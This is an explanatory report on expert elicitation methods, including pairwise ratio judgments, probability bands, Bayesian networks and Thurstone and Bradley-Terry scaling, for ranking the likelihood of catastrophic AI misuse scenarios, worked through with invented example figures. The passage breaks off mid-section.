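# Expert elicitation methods for comparing the likelihood of catastrophic AI misuse scenarios

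## What is being compared, and why are experts asked?

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, recording and combining experts' quantitative judgments. Engineers and risk analysts use it when events are too rare to estimate their likelihood from past records. Researchers now apply it to the misuse of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, including large language models. A company or public body trying to prevent a catastrophe has to decide which kind of attack to guard against first, with very few past cases to go by.

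### Routes, scenarios and four ways to rank them

A *misuse route* is a class of ways people could use an AI system to cause severe harm, defined by the type of actor, the type of harm and the means of access to the model. A route is too broad for anyone to estimate its likelihood. For example, "criminals attack infrastructure with the help of a public chatbot" covers both an hour's outage at one water company and a national blackout. A *scenario* narrows a route by specifying an actor, a target, a threshold of harm and a period, so that experts can judge its likelihood. The *catastrophic threshold* is the number of deaths, or the amount of damage, above which an event counts as catastrophic.

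This report uses three scenarios as a running example. Scenario A is a cyberattack on infrastructure, B is a biological attack on the public, and C is a chemical attack on the public. In all three, the attackers do not act for a state, and they use a publicly available AI model while preparing or carrying out the attack. The attack happens in 2027 and kills at least 100 people.

Which of the three scenarios is "worst" depends on the quantity being compared. *Likelihood* is the average number of times a scenario is expected to occur in the period. For rare events, this nearly equals the probability that the scenario occurs at all. For example, an expected 0.01 attacks a year means a chance of just under 1% that any attack occurs in a given year. *Harm* is the damage if the event occurs. *Risk* combines likelihood and harm, most simply by multiplying them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced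 AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses an international safety standard's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Uplift* is the increase in likelihood or harm from access to an AI system, compared with no such access.

The figures below are invented and estimate nothing. They suppose that every attacker who can use an AI model does so.

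| Scenario | Attacks a year with AI | Attacks a year without AI | Deaths per attack | Expected deaths a year with AI | Uplift: extra attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cyber | 0.010 | 0.008 | 200 | 2 | 0.002 |
| B, biological | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.0006 |
| C, chemical | 0.004 | 0.001 | 300 | 1.2 | 0.003 |

The order is A, C, B by likelihood and B, C, A by harm. Harm can differ between the scenarios because their shared threshold sets a minimum number of deaths but no maximum. The order is B, A, C by risk and C, A, B by uplift. If uplift means the ratio of the two frequencies instead of the difference, B overtakes A (2.5 times against 1.25).

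A developer has reason to care about uplift in particular, because safeguards on a model can at best remove what the model adds. On these figures, a perfect safeguard would save 0.4 expected deaths a year against A, 6 against B and 0.9 against C. An expert asked only "which of these is the bigger concern?" could defend choosing any of the three.

### From attackers to expected harm

Each frequency in the table stands for a chain of simpler quantities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their misuse models from four factors. Their organisation, SaferAI, works on AI risk management and has applied the method mainly to cyberattacks. The factors are the number of actors who mount this type of attack (N), the attempts each makes in a year (a), the probability that each necessary step succeeds (p₁, p₂ and so on), and the harm from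 a successful attack (H):

expected harm per year = N × a × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × H

Multiplying the first three factors gives the absolute frequency, such as 0.01 times a year. The multiplication is valid only if each p is the chance that a step succeeds *given that the earlier steps have succeeded*.

Scenario A's row could describe twenty groups that each make one attempt every two years, for a total of 10 attempts a year. An attempt has three steps, with success probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%, so one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. That gives 0.01 successful attacks a year and, at 200 deaths per attack, 2 expected deaths a year. If four of the twenty groups would never have tried without an AI model, the frequency without AI is 0.008 attacks a year.

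In this version, all of the uplift comes from recruitment, and attackers are no more skilled than before. AI could instead raise the number of attempts each attacker makes, the odds of success at some step, or the deaths per attack. Murray and colleagues treat actors and attempts separately because a model may give more people an incentive to attack and may also let each of them attack faster.

Most published evidence about dangerous AI bears on only one part of the formula, the p's. Developers test what a model can do, and the results contain little information about how many people want to attack, or whom. Touzet and colleagues describe a risk model that takes a capability score and should produce a likelihood and an amount of harm.

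### Where judgment replaces data

Historical data exists for some of the factors in the world without AI. Murray and colleagues start from historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and have a specialist review each scenario. These records are fuller for ordinary cybercrime than for mass-casualty attacks. The scarcity of recent biological attacks sets a useful upper bound on their frequency, but doesn't show how far below that bound the true frequency lies.

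There is much less evidence about uplift. Murray and colleagues write that reports of real incidents involving AI are too few for statistics, and that a report about an old model may be of little use for judging a new one. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, explain why better testing alone will not provide the missing evidence. They separate three questions about a system and a malicious use: whether the system could serve that use at all, how well it would do so, and whether people actually use it that way. Testers can work on the first two before release. The third is closest to likelihood, but attackers hide what they do, so investigators see a skewed sample. Likelihood also depends on attackers' skills, resources and intentions, which are hard to find out.

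So the analysts ask experts to estimate how AI capabilities would affect the risk. In the SaferAI procedure, an expert sees a task from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems for AI systems) and assumes that it is the hardest task a model can reliably solve. The expert then estimates the value of one factor if the attackers had that model, such as the chance that a criminal group completes a given step. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. The analysts repeat this for about five levels of difficulty.

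They also ran a small check on the review of their no-AI estimates. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities that one cybersecurity reviewer had to assess, along with the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can spot a badly wrong estimate, which is easier than producing a good one, but the evidence comes from one person in the field with the best records.

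An expert's range can easily mix two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Even if everyone knew that C occurs 0.004 times a year on average, nobody could know whether it would occur in 2027. *Epistemic* uncertainty is the expert's own lack of knowledge about that average. Murray and colleagues want their ranges to express only epistemic uncertainty.

A single probability doesn't show how sure an expert is of the underlying frequency. Suppose one expert is sure that the frequency of C is 0.004 a year, while another gives even odds to 0.0008 and 0.0072. Both put the chance of an attack in 2027 at about 0.4%. The second expert could in principle learn from events, but only very slowly. After five years without an attack, the odds would be about 51 to 49 in favour of the lower figure. At frequencies this low, waiting for data is not a realistic alternative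 to asking experts.

### Who needs the comparison

Developers need to compare the likelihood of misuse scenarios to divide effort among safeguards, because building filters against one type of request takes time from others. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, need the comparison to choose among tests. Murray and colleagues combine published lists of attackers, targets and attack types and count 560 possible scenarios in cyber offence alone, before discarding the implausible ones. Regulators may want a ceiling on risk, as in American aviation, where catastrophic failure conditions must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Governments also plan for very different threats together. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues cite, places pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact.

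*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found that researchers have become good at writing catastrophic AI scenarios but have few systematic ways to assign them probabilities or compare their importance. This makes the scenarios hard to use for deciding which safeguards to prioritize.

The law pushes developers to assess risks but does not require them to compare those risks. In the European Union, providers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement set to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code commit, in Measure 3.3, to model each systemic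 risk with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and to build on scenarios they have developed. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define that standard and that the field has no consensus on one.

Measure 3.4 also requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, though a verbal grade such as "moderate" is enough. Measure 3.1 lists expert panels as one optional source of information among several. None of these measures requires a company to rank its risks. However, Measure 4.1 requires it to decide whether each risk and the *overall* risk are acceptable, and it is hard to see how a company could judge the overall risk without a view of the individual risks' relative size.

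California requires less on this point. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how they apply safeguards. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. These reporting duties don't include probabilities or a ranking. The law takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

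The statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, so B and C can qualify. It covers a cyberattack only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A developer that assessed only the risks the statute defines could therefore leave out A whenever people direct the attack.

Companies' own documents do little to fill the gap. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores for prioritizing the most severe and probable risks ranged from 0 to 75%. No developer published probability or severity scores for its risk models, which describe how a model's capability could lead to harm. Cohere, which scored highest on that criterion, rates the likelihood and severity of types of harm from low to very high.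 NVIDIA's scoring formula multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but apparently isn't linked to any particular scenario.

The reviewers belong to SaferAI, which advocates the style of risk management they were measuring companies against. They also read only the frameworks, and a company may rank its risks internally without publishing the result. Some frameworks have changed since. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version they scored. Still, the frameworks they reviewed contained no published scores, so outsiders could not check how any of the twelve companies had set its priorities.

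### When two experts answer different questions

If an interviewer doesn't define "catastrophic" when asking how many times more likely a catastrophic cyberattack is than a catastrophic biological attack, experts could answer with very different thresholds in mind. California's definition requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, xAI's threshold was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

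Two experts can hold the same beliefs about the world and still give different answers. Suppose both think that cyberattacks causing over $1 billion in damage happen 0.1 times a year and that cyberattacks killing over 1,000 people happen 0.0001 times a year. They think the corresponding rates for biological attacks are 0.001 and 0.0005. The expert who is thinking of money answers that the cyberattack is 100 times more likely, while the one who is thinking of deaths answers that the biological attack is five times more likely. Their ratios differ by a factor of 500, and more evidence about attackers or models would not bring them closer, because the experts already agree on how often each kind of attack happens.

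"AI-assisted" is just as ambiguous. One expert may count any attack in which someone consulted a chatbot, while another may count only attacks that would have failed without it. In the running example, any use of AI counts, so the likelihoods include attacks that would have happened anyway, and experts have to be asked about uplift separately.

Breaking a scenario into smaller steps does not solve the problem and can reintroduce it in a form that is harder to notice. Small steps are easier to judge and to match with a test, but Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate a narrow step may each picture a different mechanism, and the product of their answers may then describe no attack that could take place. Experts who are asked about the whole outcome can imagine different paths and still estimate the same event, provided that the actor, target, threshold and period are fixed in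 writing before anyone gives a number.

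## Why ask for comparisons instead of absolute frequencies?

Even when experts are all answering the same question, they still have to estimate an absolute frequency. In the running example, the correct answers (using invented figures) are 0.010 attacks a year for A and 0.0010 for B, and hardly anyone has practice telling such numbers apart. In a *pairwise ratio judgment*, the interviewer instead asks "how many times more likely is A than B?", and the expert can answer "about ten" without estimating how likely either attack is. This helps if experts are poor at estimating absolute frequencies and their errors about A and B are similar enough to cancel in the ratio.

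### Why tiny probabilities are hard to state

Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to get better forecasts from people, described the difficulty of estimating very small probabilities in a 2023 post about the institute's plans. People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but they give it far too much weight when someone asks them to think about it, so asking about the event changes their belief. The post leaves open whether even good forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a thousandfold difference.

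Estimates of rare events can also err much further upward than downward. If the true probability is 0.1%, an expert's estimate can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points, but too high by almost 100. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this kind of distortion as an "end-of-scale effect". It cites evidence that people overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that this avoidance can persist when researchers average many people's answers.

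The usual interview aids don't help much. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which medical specialists had to estimate several thousand conditional probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. Marking answers on a line from 0 to 1 gave them little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. They found it almost impossible to picture a hundred patients with given characteristics, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. The researchers also tried lotteries, in which an expert chooses between a bet on the event and a bet with known odds, which are adjusted until the two seem equally good. These took too long, and some described situations so rare or unethical that the specialists could hardly imagine them. The attacks in the running example are even harder to picture, because in a hundred imagined years A happens about once and B most likely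 not at all.

The wording of a question affects even experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked some questions in the form "by which year is there a 50% chance of this?" and others in the form "how likely is this within 25 years?" A coherent forecaster's answers to both forms would lie on a single curve, but the respondents' answers did not, and the wording affected every prediction question in the survey. The paper averaged the two versions, which produces one curve but doesn't show which wording came closer to what the respondents believed.

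### One survey, two formats

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the chances of global catastrophes. The two groups' estimates for AI were far apart. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not change either group's estimates much.

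FRI also put the extinction questions to the public. It recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants, and asked them for percentages. The median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the specialists' estimates. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described these results in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

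FRI then asked the same pool of people for their estimates in a different format. It first showed them the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in X in a "1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe. The median answers fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are lower than the first answers by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

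FRI changed both the format of the answer and the examples beside it, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the result. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post about the tournament, proposed testing the two changes separately, for instance by showing the same rare events as percentages. When FRI removed the least likely examples, several participants chose the lowest number still available. Karger was unsure whether these people were badly calibrated or were just trying to say "very unlikely". If they were just trying to say "very unlikely", their numbers can't be used to calculate expected harm.

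As of September 2024, FRI had not repeated the test on specialists or superforecasters. In the comments under the announcement, an FRI employee guessed that both groups' answers would change less than the public's, because the specialists had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect could be a thousand times smaller among experts and still change their answers by a factor of several hundred.

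The ratio between the two medians hardly changed. The median for AI-caused extinction was 0.4 times the median for extinction from any cause in percentages, and 0.5 times in the second format. This is weak evidence that ratios are robust, because a ratio of two medians isn't any one person's ratio, and because AI-caused extinction is part of total extinction, so a coherent ratio could never exceed 1. Still, the format moved both medians by nearly the same factor, as an advocate of comparisons would hope.

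### When errors cancel

Errors on a frequency are easiest to handle on a logarithmic scale, where each step of 1 stands for a factor of ten. An expert whose error on A is +1 has put A ten times too high, and an error of −1 means ten times too low. Write e_A and e_B for the expert's errors on A and B. Suppose that both have standard deviation s, so that s measures their typical size, and that r is the correlation between them. If an analyst divides the estimate for A by the estimate for B, the logarithm of the ratio has the error e_A − e_B, with variance

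Var(e_A − e_B) = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

A single absolute estimate has variance s², so the ratio is more accurate only if 2(1 − r) is less than 1, that is, if r exceeds 0.5.

With s equal to one order of magnitude, a single absolute estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 10. "Typically" here means one standard deviation, so about a third of the errors are larger if they follow a normal distribution. The ratio does better or worse depending on r:

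| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the log ratio | Typical error factor of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 2.1 |

At r = 0.8, an expert who overestimates A by a factor of ten will on average overestimate B by a factor of about six, so most of the error cancels in the ratio. At r = 0.2, the same expert will on average overestimate B by a factor of only about 1.6, so most of the error on A remains in the ratio, and the error on B adds to it.

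The 0.5 mark shows which number deserves more trust, not which one to use. Someone who has to rank A and B needs the ratio even at r = 0.2, and calculating it from two absolute estimates leaves the same error in it. A low r should lower confidence in the ranking, because an error of a factor of 18 would be larger than most differences that an expert is likely to report.

The two errors may also differ in size. Cybercrime has fuller records, so an expert's typical error might be a factor of 3 for A (s = 0.5) and 10 for B (s = 1). With r = 0.8, the ratio is then typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7, which is better than the absolute estimate for B but worse than the one for A. With these values, the ratio could be more accurate than the estimate for A only if r exceeded 1, which is impossible. Comparing a poorly understood scenario with a well understood one can therefore improve knowledge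 only of the first.

We can't measure r directly without knowing the true frequencies, but disagreement among experts gives indirect evidence about it. Each scenario has only one true frequency, so when experts disagree, at least some of them are wrong. If those who give higher estimates for A also give higher estimates for B, their errors are correlated. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that people in the tournament who rated one catastrophic risk as likely tended to rate the others as likely too. He thought this might reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. If someone is wrong about fragility, the mistake pushes all of that person's estimates in the same direction, and ratios remove it.

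The positive correlation is encouraging for comparisons, but it may not exceed 0.5, and the tournament compared threats as different as nuclear war and climate change. Misuse scenarios have more in common, which should raise r. A, B and C share a type of actor, a period and a threshold of deaths, and all three depend on how fast AI improves and how many people want to kill at that scale. But a specialist in biological weapons may know little about power grids, and gaps in knowledge that affect only one scenario lower r.

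The formula also accounts only for scatter, not bias. A bias that multiplies every answer by the same factor cancels out of the ratio, but a floor on the answers can distort it. In the running example, the true chances are about 1% for A, 0.4% for C and 0.1% for B. An expert who never gives a probability below 1% would answer 1% for all three, so the ratio of A to B would be 1 instead of 10. The survey participants who picked the lowest available number behaved this way, and no calculation can recover the missing differences from their answers.

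### Asking for the ratio itself

An expert asked "how many times more likely is A than B?" may never form the two absolute estimates, so the formula does not predict how large the error will be. The expert might instead consider only what differs between the scenarios, such as the number of groups able to attempt each attack. That would avoid the floor at the low end of the probability scale, but it could introduce other errors if experts are reluctant to give ratios as large as 1,000 or prefer round numbers.

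The wording of a comparison question can also mislead. For example, "How many times more likely is A than B?" implies that A is more likely. Asking first which of the two is more likely, and then by how much, is more neutral.

In a small demonstration during the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed lower than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and revised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer is around 1 in 50,000, so her error shrank from a factor of more than 20 to a factor of 1.4. He did not claim that such comparisons improve guesses on average.

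Morris and FRI suggest testing a similar method from psychophysics, the study of how people judge sensations such as loudness. The interviewer names a familiar risk and asks whether the unfamiliar one is higher or lower. Researchers can check such methods on events of known frequency, such as lightning deaths. By September 2024, FRI had early results from a few hundred people in which some formats gave more accurate answers than others on rare events, though Karger was not sure that these results would hold up. Accuracy on such tests may not carry over to a biological attack that kills more than 100 people with the help of AI, because past data help predict next year's lightning deaths but no comparable record exists for such an attack.

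*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) raises a philosophical objection to treating comparisons as the natural or easier kind of judgment. It cites decades of experiments in which people's comparisons of probabilities break basic rules. For example, people have ranked a detailed story as more likely than the broader event that includes it, even though every occurrence of the story is also an occurrence of the event. The number of pairs to check for coherence also grows quickly with the number of events. The paper concludes that comparisons have no obvious practical advantage over numbers.

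One objection to bare comparisons ("A is more likely than B", without a ratio) concerns coherence more than accuracy. An expert can be slightly incoherent and still be much closer to the truth than one whose estimates are all a million times too low. But the objection's warning about detailed stories does apply to misuse scenarios. If the description of A is vivid and that of B is dry, an expert may rate A too high relative to B, and that error does not cancel out in the comparison. Interviewers can reduce this risk by writing all scenarios at the same level of detail.

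Ratios help the people who read the results. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing risks in the "1 in X" format with different denominators. Some readers think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. If scenarios A, B and C have chances of roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 250 a year, "A is ten times as likely as B, and C is four times as likely as B" is much harder to misread than those three figures.

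### Which decisions need an absolute figure?

A developer dividing a fixed budget among safeguards may need to know only the ratios between their benefits. In the running example, a perfect safeguard would prevent 6 expected deaths a year against B, 0.9 against C and 0.4 against A. If every frequency behind these figures is ten times too high, the true figures are 0.6, 0.09 and 0.04. A developer with one team of engineers should still begin with B if the three safeguards cost the same and work equally well. To inform this decision, experts have to compare the scenarios by uplift rather than by likelihood.

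Ratios between scenarios can't determine how large the budget should be, whether to build a particular safeguard, or whether the money would do more good outside AI safety. Suppose a safeguard against B costs $20 million a year and the developer values each life saved at $10 million. The safeguard is worth more than it costs on the first set of figures ($60 million) and less on the second ($6 million).

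A limit on expected annual damage also requires an absolute figure. Suppose a regulator allows at most 10 expected deaths a year from all three scenarios together. The running example totals 13.2, which is over the limit. But if a panel knew only the deaths per attack and how likely the scenarios are relative to each other, even perfectly, it couldn't tell whether the total was 13.2 or 1.32, and so whether it was over the limit.

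Some existing thresholds have this form, such as Google DeepMind's for cyberattacks, which refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes it in a comparison of three leading AI companies' thresholds, and proposes turning such wording into common minimum standards that outsiders can audit. The paper measures harm as expected harm per year, calculated for each type of attack with a formula like that of Murray and colleagues.

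Their attempt shows how hard absolute figures are to get. For cybercrime, they start from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. Most of the other inputs are their own illustrative values. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to support any number. They do use a relative judgment for one input, how people access a model. Public access through a programming interface counts as 1, restricted access as less, and freely downloadable models can count as more.

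Narayanan and Kapoor would keep some absolute estimates out of public decisions. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters of AI-caused extinction have no reference class, or set of similar past cases, from which to derive a rate. They accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that probabilities help people reason about events without a clear reference class and state more exactly what they expect. For misuse, the objection is weaker for A, which has related cases in cybercrime records, than for B. Asking for ratios doesn't answer the objection, because a comparison with B still requires judging a scenario that lacks such cases. Ratios only avoid the part of the error that B shares with the other scenarios.

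Even where ratios are enough, ranking scenarios by likelihood alone can set the wrong priority. Suppose an expert judges A to be four times as likely as B, but an attack of type B does twenty times the harm. B then has 20 ÷ 4 = 5 times the expected harm, yet a developer who ranked by likelihood would put it second. This fivefold difference is itself uncertain. If the harm figures are exact and s is one order of magnitude, the chance that A actually has the greater expected harm is about 13% at r = 0.8 and 29% at r = 0.2. In practice the harm figures are uncertain too, and experts' estimates tend to vary even more for open-ended quantities such as deaths, so the true chance of a wrong order is higher.

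A panel can serve both kinds of decision by estimating the absolute frequency of one scenario and the ratio of each other scenario's frequency to it. Any error in that first estimate then carries over to the absolute frequencies calculated for all the other scenarios.

### Bands, networks and degrees of ignorance

Asking for ratios is one response to the weakness of precise probabilities. Another is to use coarser absolute estimates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) take this second approach in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, which adapts a method engineers developed for nuclear power and spaceflight. Assessors trace how a property of an AI system could lead to harm in society, document their assumptions, and place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that precise probabilities are inappropriate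 where historical data is scarce or doesn't exist.

Unlike ratios, bands give absolute estimates, which a regulator can compare with a limit. They are also easier for the expert, who only has to place B between 0.0001 and 0.001 a year. But they are imprecise for comparing scenarios. If each band spans a factor of 10, two scenarios in the same band can differ in likelihood by a factor of almost 10, and two in neighbouring bands can differ by a factor of almost 100 or hardly at all. If the severity bands are equally wide, a scenario's expected harm, which is its likelihood multiplied by its severity, can be anywhere within a hundredfold range. The bands could easily fail to show a fivefold difference in expected harm, such as the one between B and A.

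Coarse answers may also lose some of what forecasters know. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that, in her team's study of geopolitical forecasts, scales with too few categories made forecasts less accurate and hurt the best forecasters' accuracy most. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. In the extinction survey, by contrast, the format influenced answers far more than the participants' knowledge did. Practice probably explains the difference. Geopolitical forecasters can learn from outcomes within months or years, but nobody has had such feedback on catastrophic misuse. Bands therefore lose less information here than in ordinary forecasting, though how much less is unknown.

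A third approach links expert judgment to the results of tests on a model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticize the cyber thresholds in companies' safety frameworks because many rest only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence about harm. They want quantitative thresholds, so that a developer can see when a model is approaching one. They use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables that feed into it. When new evidence fixes or shifts one variable, the analyst recalculates the rest. Their example is phishing, the use of messages to trick people.

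A network with three variables can show the mechanism, again with invented numbers. Before any test, an expert gives a 25% chance that a new model is capable enough to matter for scenario A. The expert expects A to happen 0.016 times a year if the model is capable and 0.008 times if it isn't, so the expected frequency is 0.25 × 0.016 + 0.75 × 0.008 = 0.010. The developer then runs a test that 80% of capable models and 20% of other models would pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable rises to 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or 57%, and the expected frequency rises to about 0.0126. If the threshold for stronger safeguards were 0.012 attacks a year, the developer would now need to add them.

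Readers can inspect the reasoning in the network, and analysts can update the result after a later incident or a better test without a new round of interviews. The network still depends on judgment, because someone had to supply 0.016 and 0.008, and people are bad at estimating numbers like these. Asking for ratios can help, since an expert may be more comfortable saying that a capable model doubles the frequency of A than giving either frequency. The network then needs only one absolute figure for this scenario.

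In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) questions whether probability is the right language. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One of the three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability of rolling a star. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, and only two are known to be blank, so as many as four could have stars. Lohn calls 1/6 the *Belief* in a star and 4/6 its *Plausibility*. The gap between them comes from ignorance about the three hidden sides.

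For AI risks, he suggests that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Two experts who both give a probability of 25% could divide their confidence differently, and a policymaker should treat them differently. One might claim to know the odds and answer 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The other might have almost no evidence either way, but find the small amount in favour a third as strong as the amount against, and answer 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996.

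Experts know more about some scenarios than others, and a single ratio can hide this. Suppose an expert assigns 0.005 to A happening and 0.975 to A not happening, and leaves 0.02 uncommitted. For B, the same three figures are 0.0005, 0.80 and 0.1995. A's Belief is ten times B's, but B's Plausibility is eight times A's (0.20 against 0.025). A judgment of "ten to one for A" would hide that the expert is much less able to rule out B. A developer might put safeguards where Belief is high and fund research where the gap between Belief and Plausibility is wide.

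The drawback is that these figures often don't give a single ranking, which a developer with one team to assign needs. Experts also have to state more numbers, some as small as the probabilities they replace, which brings back the problem of format. Lohn's simplest proposal avoids most of this by asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An interviewer can ask an expert both questions about each scenario, in words, before asking for any ratio.

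## How do pairwise ratio judgments become a scale of likelihood?

When an expert compares scenarios two at a time, the analyst has to turn the separate answers into one number for each scenario. The method depends on whether the interviewer asked which scenario in each pair is more likely, which produces a choice, or how many times more likely it is, which produces a ratio. *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities* (Seaver and Stillwell, 1983), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a method for each question. The commission needed probabilities for mistakes by power plant operators, many of them very small, and had few records to estimate them from.

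Choosing the more likely of two events is easier for an expert than estimating the ratio between their likelihoods. The manual cites a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people could generally tell which of two events was more likely if one was at least twice as likely as the other, but they were not very good at estimating how many times more likely it was. If analysts could calculate ratios from choices alone, they would not need to ask experts to estimate them.

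### What choices can reveal

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of how people choose between two items. He assumed that each time someone considers scenario A, their impression of its likelihood is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) around A's typical value. The person compares one draw for A with one draw for B and chooses the higher. Almost everyone makes the same choice when the typical values are far apart, and the choices split more evenly as the values get closer, so an analyst can estimate the distance between them from the split.

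Suppose 20 experts compare the three scenarios of the running example. Fifteen choose A over B, 12 choose B over C, and 17 choose A over C. The analyst uses a table of the normal distribution to convert these proportions (75%, 60% and 85%) into distances of 0.67, 0.25 and 1.04. The analyst then averages each scenario's distances from all three scenarios, counting its distance from itself as zero. This gives scale values of 0.57 for A, −0.14 for B and −0.43 for C, so the gap between A and B is about two and a half times the gap between B and C.

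Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler model in 1952, which usually gives similar results. Each scenario i has a positive weight w_i, and the probability that an expert chooses i over j is

P(i chosen over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

If A has a weight of 3 and B a weight of 1, experts choose A 75% of the time.

The 3 is the odds that an expert picks A over B, and it doesn't mean that A is three times as likely. The weights measure how reliably experts can tell the scenarios apart. Suppose A were 1.5 times as likely as B and the records were so good that every expert knew it. All 20 would choose A, and no finite ratio of weights would be large enough to fit their answers. If A were a hundred times as likely but the experts were almost guessing, perhaps 11 of the 20 would choose it, and the ratio would be only 1.2.

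To get from Thurstone's scale to probabilities, Seaver and Stillwell assume a logarithmic relationship:

log p = a × s + b

Here s is a scenario's scale value and p its probability. The constant b shifts all the estimates up or down together, and a stretches or compresses the distances between them. To find both constants, the analyst needs at least two events whose probabilities are known or can be estimated separately. If A is set at 0.010 attacks a year and B at 0.0010, the 20 experts' choices imply about 0.0004 for C. If A were 0.002 instead, the same choices would imply about 0.00075 for C, and the ratio of B to C would fall from 2.6 to 1.3.

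The method also fails when there is too little disagreement. If one expert always chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, the answers give the order of the scenarios but not how much more likely one is than another. In the Bradley–Terry model, weights in the proportions 100 : 10 : 1 give these three answers a joint probability of 82%. Weights of 10,000 : 100 : 1 give them 98%, and still larger ratios raise the probability further, so there is no best set of weights. Asking more experts doesn't help if they all agree.

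The same problem can arise for a single scenario even when the panel is divided on most pairs. Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984), in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, warn that if every expert ranks one event above all the others, its estimated probability becomes more or less arbitrary. They advise analysts to compare only events of roughly similar probability. That advice suits misuse scenarios poorly, because a developer would want to know whether one scenario is far more likely than the rest, and by how much.

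### Weights from ratios

Unlike a choice of the likelier of two scenarios, a ratio judgment records how much likelier it is, so even one expert's answers can produce a scale. Suppose an expert judges A to be 4 times as likely as B, B to be 2 times as likely as C, and A to be 6 times as likely as C. The expert is partly wrong, because C is four times as likely as B in the running example's table of frequencies.

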